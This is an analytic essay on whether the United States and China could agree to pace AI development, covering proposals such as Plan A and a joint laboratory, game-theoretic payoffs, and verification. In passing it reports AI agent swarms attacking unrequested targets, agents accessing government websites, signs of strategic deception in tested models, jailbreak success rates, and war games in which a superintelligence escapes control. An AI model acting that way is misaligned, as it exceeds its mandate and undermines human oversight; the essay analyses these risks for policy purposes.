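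One episode in the scenario shows how this might work. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use, which would undermine safety tests done before release. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators are alarmed. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten, and Xi agrees to ban the technique if the United States does too.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is only half an agreement. Plan A explains in detail how each country could cripple the other's economy, but it has no procedure for settling disputes before either country does so. The essay doubts that one exists, because any rule acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote. One of Plan A's authors replied that the group would welcome a better procedure, but that even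 transparency and a mutual threat would be better than the present situation.

### Whether either side would carry out the threat

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines what would happen if the deal broke down. Under Plan A, governments hold back software improvements while computing power keeps growing, by about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. One that would have taken a year without the deal could take about two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040. If either country expected the other to break the deal, it would have a strong reason to move first.

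Much therefore depends on the threat of destruction, and Forethought doubts that a government would carry it out. A country whose rival had broken Plan A would leave the rival's data centres alone because it would lose its own in return, just as each side in a nuclear standoff holds back because the other would retaliate. An attacker might also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could replace the data centres, and by then these could be most of the physical economy.

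The threat might weaken over time because the more prosperity the deal brings, the more a country would lose by carrying the threat out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mutual destruction would do a country 20 units of harm, and that ignoring a breach risks a disaster that would do it 100. Even if carrying out the threat removed that risk completely, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster were above 20%. Once the economy depends so heavily on AI that mutual destruction would do 50 units of harm, the chance would have to be above 50%, so a breach would have to look more dangerous before either country punished it.

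Carrying out the threat would leave China much further behind the United States. In Plan A's projections for 2040, China has a little over half as much computing power as the United States. But each country also keeps some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, and the United States has ten times as many of these as China. *Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the opposite concern, that China might destroy everyone's data centres on purpose because its economy depends on them less. Either incentive would make the threat a poor guide to how dangerous an AI project was.

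Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that destroying the data centres is meant to involve a huge loss, which a government would accept only to prevent something it feared more, such as a rival about to gain complete dominance. He accepts that other countries might back down if the United States broke the deal but argued plausibly that its superintelligence would be safe. In that case, he says, they would at least have had several years to study the danger, and would have judged it too small to justify destroying the data centres. He worries most that regulators would misjudge the danger.

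Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but it is an odd remedy in a plan meant to keep AI under human control. Its other suggestion, to stop adding computing power and let software improve slowly, seems better. If the deal then failed, a race would start from a less dangerous position. However, stealing software is easier than hiding data centres, and progress through software may produce systems whose reasoning is harder for people to follow. Kokotajlo calls the second suggestion a very reasonable alternative.

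Plan A is meant to prevent either country's lead from growing. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, in ten years the United States would pull ahead by a factor of about nine. The plan therefore confines the fastest growth to zones that all parties can monitor. It also makes research public, so Chinese companies would catch up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Washington is most likely to refuse the concessions likely to attract Beijing, and that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Forethought adds that if the deal collapsed, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race than it is today.

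Sudden danger might still make such a deal acceptable. Kokotajlo says his group has run about 100 war games, and in quite a few of them the United States and China agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late, after a superintelligence had escaped control.

### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the two governments jointly own the world's best AI laboratory. The two countries would share the most capable models, not just safety knowledge. Goldstein and Salib reject a halt to frontier AI development because it would mean giving up new medicines and economic growth, whereas nuclear disarmament frees money for other uses, such as schools.

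Their proposal relies on models being copyable at almost no cost, so a leader could let its rival catch up immediately. But a promise to share would not be credible, because either country could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one. They therefore propose a joint laboratory that would combine a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investments to it. As long as the laboratory is the best in the world, each government would know that it has the best models. Each country would get its own version of the model, and the two would divide the computing power for running it roughly equally.

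The laboratory would make cooperation more valuable, because both countries would keep the benefits of AI. Racing alone would be worth less, because a country already using the best models would be hard to dominate. Neither country would gain an advantage over the other, which addresses the concern for relative gains. Goldstein and Salib also expect less pressure to cut corners on safety. But a laboratory with both countries' money and researchers might advance faster than any company does now, so it would need a separate commitment to pace its work.

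In an earlier article, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that a close race strengthens the case for a truce. They wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched some recent American ones and led many Americans to call for racing harder. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a head start of nine and a half miles might reasonably run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race. The United States and China would do this by agreeing to reach transformative AI (powerful enough to guarantee military and economic dominance) at about the same time, which would preserve the balance of power.

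The argument assumes that losing the race would hurt a country much more than winning would help it. Suppose calling off the race is worth 0, winning is worth 10 and losing is worth −100. A country with an even chance of winning then expects −45 from racing, and would need a chance above about 91% to prefer racing. But if losing is worth only −10, a country with an even chance expects 0 from racing and has no reason to prefer calling it off, unless it dislikes risk.

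A country has less interest in a truce as its lead grows. Goldstein and Salib accept that each step ahead may be worth more than the last, especially once AI speeds up AI research. For example, a 5% advantage in AI might bring a country 5% more of the world's economic output, while a 10% advantage might bring 20% more. They say a country then has more reason to invest as it gets further ahead. The leader might therefore leave the joint laboratory when its rival most needs it to continue.

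Keeping the joint laboratory ahead of secret national projects would also be difficult. A secret project could use everything the laboratory discovered and add its own advances, so each government would suspect that the other had something better. Goldstein and Salib reply that the most powerful models will need large, conspicuous facilities, and that governments would need to watch only the very best projects. Agreeing to divide computing power equally could be just as hard. In Plan A's scenario, the United States has about ten times as much as China before any deal. In 1946, the United States proposed international ownership of atomic energy, another dangerous technology, and the plan failed.

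### Technology in return for restraint

A leader could share only part of what it knows and ask the follower to stop competing in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models such a bargain. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs. In the model, only the follower stops its research, while the leader continues towards a breakthrough that Stafford and Trager call transformative AI.

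In every round of the model, each state decides whether to fund research, which may bring a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. After any discovery, the leader decides how much to share. Under the bargain, the follower does no research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side breaks the bargain, both go back to racing, though the follower may give up instead if it is too far behind.

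The follower accepts because it gains knowledge as fast as its own research would on average provide it, without paying for the research, and avoids repeating the leader's accidents. In return, it gives up its chance of making the breakthrough first. The leader becomes certain of winning and suffers fewer accidents, but has to share the benefits of its older discoveries. It prefers sharing to racing when the follower is close enough to be a real threat, or when the follower's accidents would be harmful enough.

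In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research lowers a state's payoff by 1 a round and produces a discovery 40% of the time. A discovery is worth 0.9 a round to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each if both have it. Each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, after which the winner gains 1 a round and the other state loses 4.

| Follower's distance behind | Follower accepts? | Leader shares? | Result |
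|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | No | Yes | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Yes | No | Race |

Stafford and Trager describe a Goldilocks effect, in which the two sides can make a deal only when the gap between them is moderate. A follower that is very close would rather try to win, and a leader that is far ahead sees no need to share. Larger stakes can make a deal easier, because the leader then has more to fear from a race. If the penalty for losing is 1 a round instead of 4, the follower accepts a deal at any distance but the leader never shares. The effect also depends on the value of ordinary AI progress. If that value is low, a distant follower gives up without a deal, and if it is too high, the two sides can't reach a deal at any gap.

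If the leader pays the follower cash to stop racing instead of sharing technology, the deal can collapse before it starts. The leader would keep advancing while the follower stood still, until the follower was too far behind to race and the leader had no reason to keep paying. A follower that foresaw this would start racing before the gap became too wide. The leader, foreseeing that, would stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning repeats back to the start of the deal. Sharing technology avoids this problem because the follower never falls further behind, so its threat to resume racing remains credible. Cash can still work in some cases, such as when discoveries are rare enough that the leader would keep paying for a long time.

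Stafford and Trager also find that some bargains hold even when one side cannot observe the other. In one version, the follower can do research secretly, but the breakthrough may be so distant, or accidents so harmful, that secret research isn't worth the expense. In another, the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader promises to share something at fixed intervals. This arrangement can fail through bad luck, because the follower cannot tell a leader that has found nothing new from one that is cheating.

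Stafford and Trager's bargain seems a poor fit for China. The follower must let the leader win, and their model ends the contest there, so the bargain includes no promise about what the winner will do afterwards. A Chinese government that feared American dominance would be giving up its only protection in return for older technology. The model also suggests this, since raising the harm of losing from 1 to 4 made the closest follower refuse. Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory, by contrast, gives both countries transformative AI together, so a close race makes it more attractive to both.

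### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that did not have it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Some could have built a bomb fairly soon, so the superpowers had reason to listen. The superpowers revised the draft from the second half of 1967, and the United Nations General Assembly approved it in June 1968. Article IV promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

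In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear states within a decade. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 have the ability to make them. Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to do without them, but they acknowledge other causes, including protection by nuclear-armed allies.

Historians and political scientists disagree about how much the bargain achieved. Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, argues that the United States was not committed to helping states that renounced the bomb, and that it helped some countries outside the treaty. Other studies in their review find that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of them finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging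 Technology* reports a robust debate over whether the regime built around the IAEA has done more harm than good. Sharing civilian technology would be at least as serious a problem for AI, because knowledge that helps a country run ordinary models may also help it build dangerous ones.

The treaty is also a limited precedent for relations between the United States and China. The United States and the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons and wanted to stop others from getting them. Neither asked the other to give up its weapons programme in return for civilian reactors. The closest equivalent today would be for the United States and China to offer other countries access to AI if those countries did not try to build superintelligence. The United States and China would still be free to race each other.

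## What each government stands to gain and lose

The payoffs in the models so far are all assumptions. Whether the United States and China face a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or some other game depends on how each government ranks the possible outcomes. Outsiders cannot observe these rankings and can only infer them from what each government says and does. This section mainly considers agreed pacing, because a government needs no unusual preferences to want a warning line.

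### From evidence to payoffs

An estimate of payoffs must specify whose payoffs it describes. In Washington the president can accept or refuse a deal with Beijing, but the officials around him don't all want the same thing. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which relays a CNN report, describes divisions within the administration over selling advanced chips abroad and says Treasury Secretary Bessent challenged Commerce Secretary Lutnick in the White House Situation Room early in November. In Beijing the party leadership decides, and it argues in private. AI companies have their own payoffs, which matter wherever a government can't or won't overrule the companies.

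A comparison of gains and losses should use the options each government really has, which go beyond "restrain" and "race." Washington can also race while denying China the chips it needs, or slow down only as far as its lead allows. China can try to reach the frontier first, or follow close behind and put most of its effort into using AI. In a two-by-two table, a government that follows looks restrained, although it may have given nothing up.

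Five quantities then largely determine the payoffs:

- The chance of catastrophe, as the government sees it. A higher estimate makes racing less attractive.
- The value of winning, which raises the payoff for racing alone.
- How long a lead would last. A short lead makes winning worth less.
- The cost of falling behind, which lowers the payoff for restraining alone.
- Domestic pressure. Leaders want to stay in office, so voters, companies and party factions can raise or lower any of the payoffs.

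The value of winning depends on how long the lead lasts, which is easy to overlook. Suppose being ahead is worth 1 unit a year, a government discounts the future at 5% a year, and leads last D years on average. Winning is then worth 1/(0.05 + 1/D) units. That is 10 units if leads last 20 years on average, and about 0.5 if they last six months.

In both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, a government that expects its rival to race does best by racing too, so the fact that both countries are pushing ahead is almost no evidence of which game they are in. Suppose an observer thinks Washington's payoffs are equally likely to be those of either game. Washington might tighten its chip controls with a probability of 90% if it has Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, and 80% if it has Stag Hunt payoffs and expects China to race. Seeing new controls should then raise the observer's probability of the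 Prisoner's Dilemma only from 50% to about 53%. Washington's behaviour would be much stronger evidence if it raced on while China verifiably held back. If the probability of its doing so were 95% with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and 10% with Stag Hunt payoffs, the observer's 50% would rise to about 90%. So far neither government has had to choose whether to race while the other verifiably held back.

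The available evidence is therefore indirect. Statements to a foreign audience are weak evidence, because a government might say the same thing whatever it believed. Statements to voters or party officials are stronger, because people at home may hold the speaker to them or act on them. Measures that restrict a government's own companies are better evidence than either kind of statement.

### The United States

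Trump clearly places great value on winning the AI race. In September 2026 he said that the United States leads China in AI and "frankly, I want to keep it that way", the Associated Press reported. ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) quotes a post of 21 September in which he repeated his slogan that whoever wins AI wins and named China as the main threat. He later told the United Nations that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" the technology. That rules out a global regulator more clearly than it does a bargain with Beijing, since he and Xi Jinping had agreed in May to open official talks on AI.

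Bessent said the United States can't pause because China won't, which a government with Stag Hunt payoffs could sincerely say. Trump's reason doesn't depend on what China does. If the winner takes everything and America is ahead, a Chinese pause would only make an American victory more certain, so he would race even if China paused, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But both men were speaking to reporters or the public, and politicians tend to make their positions sound simpler than they are.

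The president also seems to think a catastrophe very unlikely. He attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces" and said they were bringing up "things that won't happen". His administration has still addressed AI security. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes an executive order and a presidential memorandum from June, which deal mainly with cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious use. These are mostly dangers from people who use AI rather than from AI that escapes control.

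In late September OpenAI confirmed that its agents (AI systems that act on their own) had gained access to websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. A few days later, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment on safety. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the right to receive reports or impose sanctions. A president who believed there was even a 10% chance of catastrophe would presumably want to see such reports.

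The best American AI models have a short lead over the best Chinese ones. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a House committee in April, put that lead at several months or more. The gap in spending is much wider. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026), an essay for Chinese readers on the state of AI and its governance, says the gap between the best models keeps narrowing. Its main example is Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July that came fourth among the 189 models in one independent comparison. Both accounts may be right, because a model's rank doesn't show how many months behind it is.

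A lead of months is worth racing for mainly if something, such as an AI that rapidly improves itself, could make it permanent before the other side catches up. Otherwise D stays small, and so does the value of winning. Trump's slogan therefore depends heavily on assumptions about how AI will develop.

### Chip controls as evidence of American aims

On 16 November 2026, as Trump set off to meet Xi in China, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. Chinese companies had been training their models on advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the new rule restricts chip exports to such data centres and requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for American licences. According to ChinaTechNews, it covers data centres that provide "significant volumes"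 of computing capacity to companies from countries under an American arms embargo. These countries include China, Iran and Russia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the rule took effect three days later.

A government that wanted to slow AI development would also have a reason to impose these chip controls, so the rule doesn't prove that Washington prefers winning to cooperating. Under Amodei's plan, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, and keeping chips from China lengthens that lead.

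The rule came ahead of Trump's visit to China. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, had advised in September against new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response, so they knew the rule might do some damage and apparently thought it worth the risk. However, such a threat can also be a bargaining move, and nothing in the rule itself shows whether Washington would trade it for something.

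The controls may not protect the lead for long. Chan thinks they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making computing power scarce, but have probably sped up China's effort to make its own chips. Chinese chips took almost 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone held at least 90% before 2023. An expert interviewed by Harvard Kennedy School similarly concludes that American policy has slowed the leading Chinese labs but may harm American interests in the long run.

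Washington may also overestimate what it would lose by slowing down. Trump says a slowdown would give China the edge, but an analysis that ChinaTechNews summarised in September argues that stronger American regulation could slow China too, because Chinese advances depend closely on American ones.

The more China relies on copying American work, the more an American slowdown would slow China too. Suppose both countries make one year's worth of progress each year, and America leads by half a year. Of China's yearly progress, 0.6 comes from its own work and 0.4 from copying America. If America halves its speed, the copied part falls to 0.2 and China slows to 0.8, so America's lead lasts 20 months. If China copied nothing and kept its full speed, the lead would last only 12 months. The real share of copying is unknown. Chan says that Chinese labs also innovate on their own, which suggests that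 an American slowdown would slow China less than it slowed America.

### American companies, employees and voters

Many people who build American AI do not share the president's view of the danger. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories include Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They want the option to slow down, but do not yet ask anyone to use it. They say each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

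Amodei went further in September. He writes that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Two things changed his mind. First, AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mostly because it increasingly helps build the next generation. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

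He proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, which Anthropic has already committed to on its own. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and verifiable.

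Some insiders are more alarmed than Amodei's measured language suggests. Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. People like him know the technology well, and many would lose money if AI development slowed, which makes their fear more credible. But they might also gain from rules that keep competitors out. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) says that Anthropic's warning should be taken seriously, but not used as a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

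These employees and executives don't decide for the United States. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump and his allies dismiss their concerns as overblown or self-serving. The employees and executives can still affect the president's incentives by increasing the domestic downsides of racing, especially if voters agree with them.

About eight in ten Americans support more AI regulation, including majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents, according to polling reported in ChinaTechNews. AI was also a major issue in the campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections. But the Associated Press reported that much of voters' anger was about data centres, which people blame for lost farmland, strained water supplies and higher electricity bills. Trump kept supporting data centres while candidates from both parties distanced themselves from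 them.

This pressure could slow American AI without making an agreement with China more likely. A voter who objects to a data centre because of the electricity bill has no particular reason to care what Beijing does. In mid-September, before the elections, Garekar described Congress as divided and inactive on AI, and thought significant legislation or global cooperation was unlikely until a major incident occurred.

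### Whether China wants the same prize

Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers are pursuing a general-purpose technology that will boost many sectors of the economy, rather than AGI. His central argument is that Beijing isn't trying to win the race that Washington worries about. National programmes such as "AI Plus" are meant to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government services. China is also putting AI into cars, drones and robots, and many of its companies give their models away so that developers around the world will build on them. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, similarly thinks China seeks dominance through widespread use of its systems and does not assume that the country with the most powerful model will win.

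If being first to the most advanced AI benefits China much less than America, China may gain so little from racing while America holds back that it would prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. A limit on only the most advanced systems would still let Chinese factories use all less advanced AI.

But a government's strategy can reflect its constraints as well as its goals. Chan himself attributes the Chinese approach partly to a shortage of computing power and capital. A country that lacks the chips to lead at the frontier will sensibly compete elsewhere, and it may change course once it has them. China is working hard to get them through a programme that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project, and its latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the export controls. The government has also set up a $138 billion venture capital fund, with robotics and other physical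 uses of AI among its main targets.

Several Chinese companies also have frontier ambitions. Chan says DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, and Xiao reports that the head of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai, another leading lab, have recently discussed it in public. Chan adds that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack. Even if China's leaders care mostly about factories, they might find it hard to ignore a Chinese company that was about to overtake the Americans.

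It is also unclear whether China is ahead in AI adoption, the contest it is supposed to prefer. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys of AI use in the two countries contradict one another, depending on their questions and criteria. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who appeared on the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), distinguishes between the races for frontier capabilities, use at home and use abroad, and doubts that China is as far ahead in adoption as many people assume. If wide use of AI brought disappointing results, Beijing would have more reason to pursue frontier capabilities.

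The accusation that Chinese companies steal American AI through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, is also evidence about what China wants. Chan cites a report in which Anthropic attributes large-scale distillation campaigns to several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek. Chan also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns that used networks of accounts to hide who was behind them. After Kimi K3 came out, Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies. Xiao recounts that China's Ministry of Commerce called such proposals double standards and AI hegemonism.

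The campaigns show that Chinese labs badly want to keep up, and they give reason to expect that a lead in software won't last. But they are weaker evidence of what Beijing would do under an agreement. A follower would want to copy the leader whatever it stood to gain or lose from an agreement, and the companies may have acted without instructions, though Beijing's defence of them suggests that it doesn't mind the copying.

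### What Beijing says at home and abroad

Chinese leaders have talked about losing control of AI more directly than Trump has. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to keep AI "always under human control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of such statements, includes the first phrase. In 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. In 2023, China's ambassador told the United Nations Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

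MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, so it had a reason to collect the encouraging statements and leave out the rest. Most of the official statements come from speeches at international meetings, where a government gives up little by talking about shared danger. The unofficial ones come from a small circle. The scientist Zeng Yi appears several times in MIRI's list, and the China Daily article about preferring to go a little slower on superintelligence is an interview with him. The article is therefore better evidence of his views than of the government's, and MIRI notes that he had already signed a call in 2023 to pause giant AI experiments.

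Articles by Chinese scholars in English are also partly meant to persuade foreigners. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, May 2026) directs most of its criticism at Washington, for treating every advance as part of a race. Xiao's September article is more useful as evidence because it criticises Beijing too. It says that Beijing has not yet publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives for the AI talks, which leaves the United States to propose many of the topics. If Beijing strongly wanted an agreement on the pace of AI development, it would probably have asked for one by now.

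The best evidence of what the Chinese Communist Party tells its own members about AI is an essay published in November in Qiushi, the party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"; Qing, 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of breaking free from human constraints. It adds that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. Because the essay is in Chinese and party officials read Qiushi for guidance, it is harder to dismiss as a message for foreigners.

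Yet these warnings take up very little of a long essay, and its proposals are cautious. The essay blames "individual countries" for repeated export controls that have eroded trust between the major powers and blocked cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. A follow-up on Qiushi's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), calls for safety red lines but also for each state to choose its own way of governing AI. It recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Neither text suggests that China should develop AI more slowly.

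Beijing has reacted badly to calls for a slowdown. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw them as an attempt to hold China back. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* cites another Chinese description of the campaign as a "Cold War tactic".

The hostile response to Amodei's proposal suggests that Beijing expected to have to slow down as well, or feared an arrangement that would keep America permanently ahead. Amodei gave some grounds for this fear by promising that pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. The response is also some evidence against the common suspicion that Beijing might support limits on AI in order to catch up, whatever it thinks of the danger. A country that is behind does gain if the leader slows down, but a government with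 that plan would have welcomed the proposal, or at least encouraged the Americans who supported it.

### What Beijing does about the danger

Knight and Singer, in the Foreign Affairs article *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), think Chinese policy on AI risk still lags behind the rhetoric, but they see some meaningful steps. In September 2025 the Chinese authorities published an updated safety framework. The framework mentions the risks that AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and that it could copy itself beyond human control. Two months earlier the Shanghai AI Lab, a major state-backed institution, had tested 18 large language models in seven areas of frontier risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of the models and warning signs of strategic deception in several.

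Knight and Singer cite American government research in which standard methods for bypassing safety controls drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's R1-0528 model 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. Beijing has traditionally worried more about politically sensitive answers than about dangerous ones. It could enforce much stricter safeguards, since it already makes companies register and censor their models, and Chorzempa describes quiet supervision of the labs. China's weak safeguards therefore probably reflect the government's priorities more than a lack of power over the companies.

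Osaji says the current five-year plan centralises control over where data centres go, which would help Beijing limit them if it ever wanted to restrain AI development. An American president would need the cooperation of Congress, the courts or the companies for many comparable measures.

### A rough estimate

The evidence supports only a loose ranking, and better evidence could overturn much of it.

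| | Washington | Beijing | What would be more telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | The president thinks it very low | The party press admits the danger, but gives no idea of its size | A regulator that delays its own country's best model for fear of losing control of it |
| Value of winning | Very high | High for economic uses, uncertain for AGI | Chinese spending on frontier training once chips are plentiful |
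| Length of a lead | Several months at present | Chinese authors expect the gap to shrink | How fast Chinese labs match the next American advance |
| Cost of falling behind | High, though it has rarely been behind | High, but already familiar | What each offers in exchange for a limit on the other |
| Domestic pressure | Voters want rules, many employees want pacing, the president wants speed | Little of it is visible | Open disagreement among Chinese ministries or companies |

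Trump's statements fit a Prisoner's Dilemma best. Beijing's position is harder to read. A government that valued economic uses above AGI and took loss of control seriously could well have Stag Hunt payoffs. Most of what China says and does is compatible with that, but also with a government that would race for the frontier if it could. One informed guess, from the 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, is that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously today, and the Qiushi essay is only a modest reason to revise that guess.

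### If the two governments have different payoffs

Suppose Washington has the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Beijing has those of the Stag Hunt. The numbers come from the first section, and the American payoff is listed first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by racing, whatever China does. China would rather hold back if the United States did, but it knows the United States will race, so it does best by racing too. Each ends up with a payoff of 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. An observer who saw both countries racing might wrongly conclude that neither wanted to stop.

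Better relations would not solve this problem. Let t be the probability that Washington assigns to Chinese restraint. Racing is then worth 1 + 4t to Washington and restraint is worth 3t, a difference of 1 + t. Washington therefore gains more from racing as it becomes more confident that Beijing will hold back, because it can safely overtake a rival that does. Inspections on Chinese soil would raise t, but racing would still be worth more. They could still help if they made it possible to punish an American breach, as in the repeated games, but only if Beijing could respond in time.

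A change in Washington's beliefs about the danger could do much more. If the administration came to think that racing alone was risky enough to lower its payoff from 5 to 2, both countries would have Stag Hunt payoffs, and mutual restraint would become stable. Trust would then start to matter, because each government would restrain itself only if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to do the same.

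Beijing would also have to know that Washington had changed its mind. If Beijing thought there was a greater than 50% chance that Washington still had its old payoffs, it would keep racing, even if it was sure that Washington would hold back under the new ones. If the payoff from being exploited were −9, a chance of just over 9% would be enough to keep Beijing racing. A private briefing that frightened the president would therefore achieve less than evidence that both governments had seen and that each knew the other had seen. John Schulman said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* for a similar reason, because it helps create common knowledge about the possible need for coordination.

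Smith wants both the American sceptics and China to become "properly scared". If Beijing, rather than Washington, underestimates the danger, an American president who fully believed Amodei's essay would still face a rival that keeps racing, and the evidence would have to persuade Beijing.

Evidence that AI is dangerous can also make racing more attractive. An AI that can take over computers across the internet endangers everyone, but a general may see it as a weapon. Take the earlier example, in which mutual restraint is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −1. If winning is worth 2 and racing alone carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 1.4. If an incident raises that chance to 40%, racing alone is worth 0.8, which is less than restraint. But if the government also concludes from the incident that winning is worth 4, the value of racing alone rises to 2. The incidents most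 likely to encourage restraint are those in which AI harms or disobeys the country that built it and gives that country no advantage.

Who reports a finding also affects whether each government trusts it. Trump's allies suspect that American AI companies are self-interested, and Beijing suspects that they serve American interests. Chinese officials would find it harder to dismiss a result from the Shanghai AI Lab as a Cold War tactic, and if American government scientists found the same thing, the White House could not easily attribute it to a company's interests. The two countries could compare such results without agreeing to slow AI development.

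## Whether cheating could be detected in time

Washington and Beijing could both want an agreement to pace or even halt AI development and still refuse to sign because neither could check whether the other was complying. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* argues that a moratorium can serve each country's own interest, but concedes in a footnote that a lack of verification could still prevent one. Inspectors would have to catch a serious breach before the cheat gained a useful lead, though they wouldn't have to catch every breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing at moderate levels of risk lasts only if hidden progress is detected soon enough.

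### How fast is fast enough

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model two countries that already have an agreement on AI. Their report is about a proposed tamper-resistant device, fitted to each AI chip, that could report what the chip has done or stop it from breaking a rule. The model itself works for any method of detection. Each country either keeps the agreement or secretly breaks it. Once the other side notices a breach, the agreement collapses and both countries race. The payoffs have four ingredients:

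- U(C) is the value of keeping the agreement, which they set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both countries.
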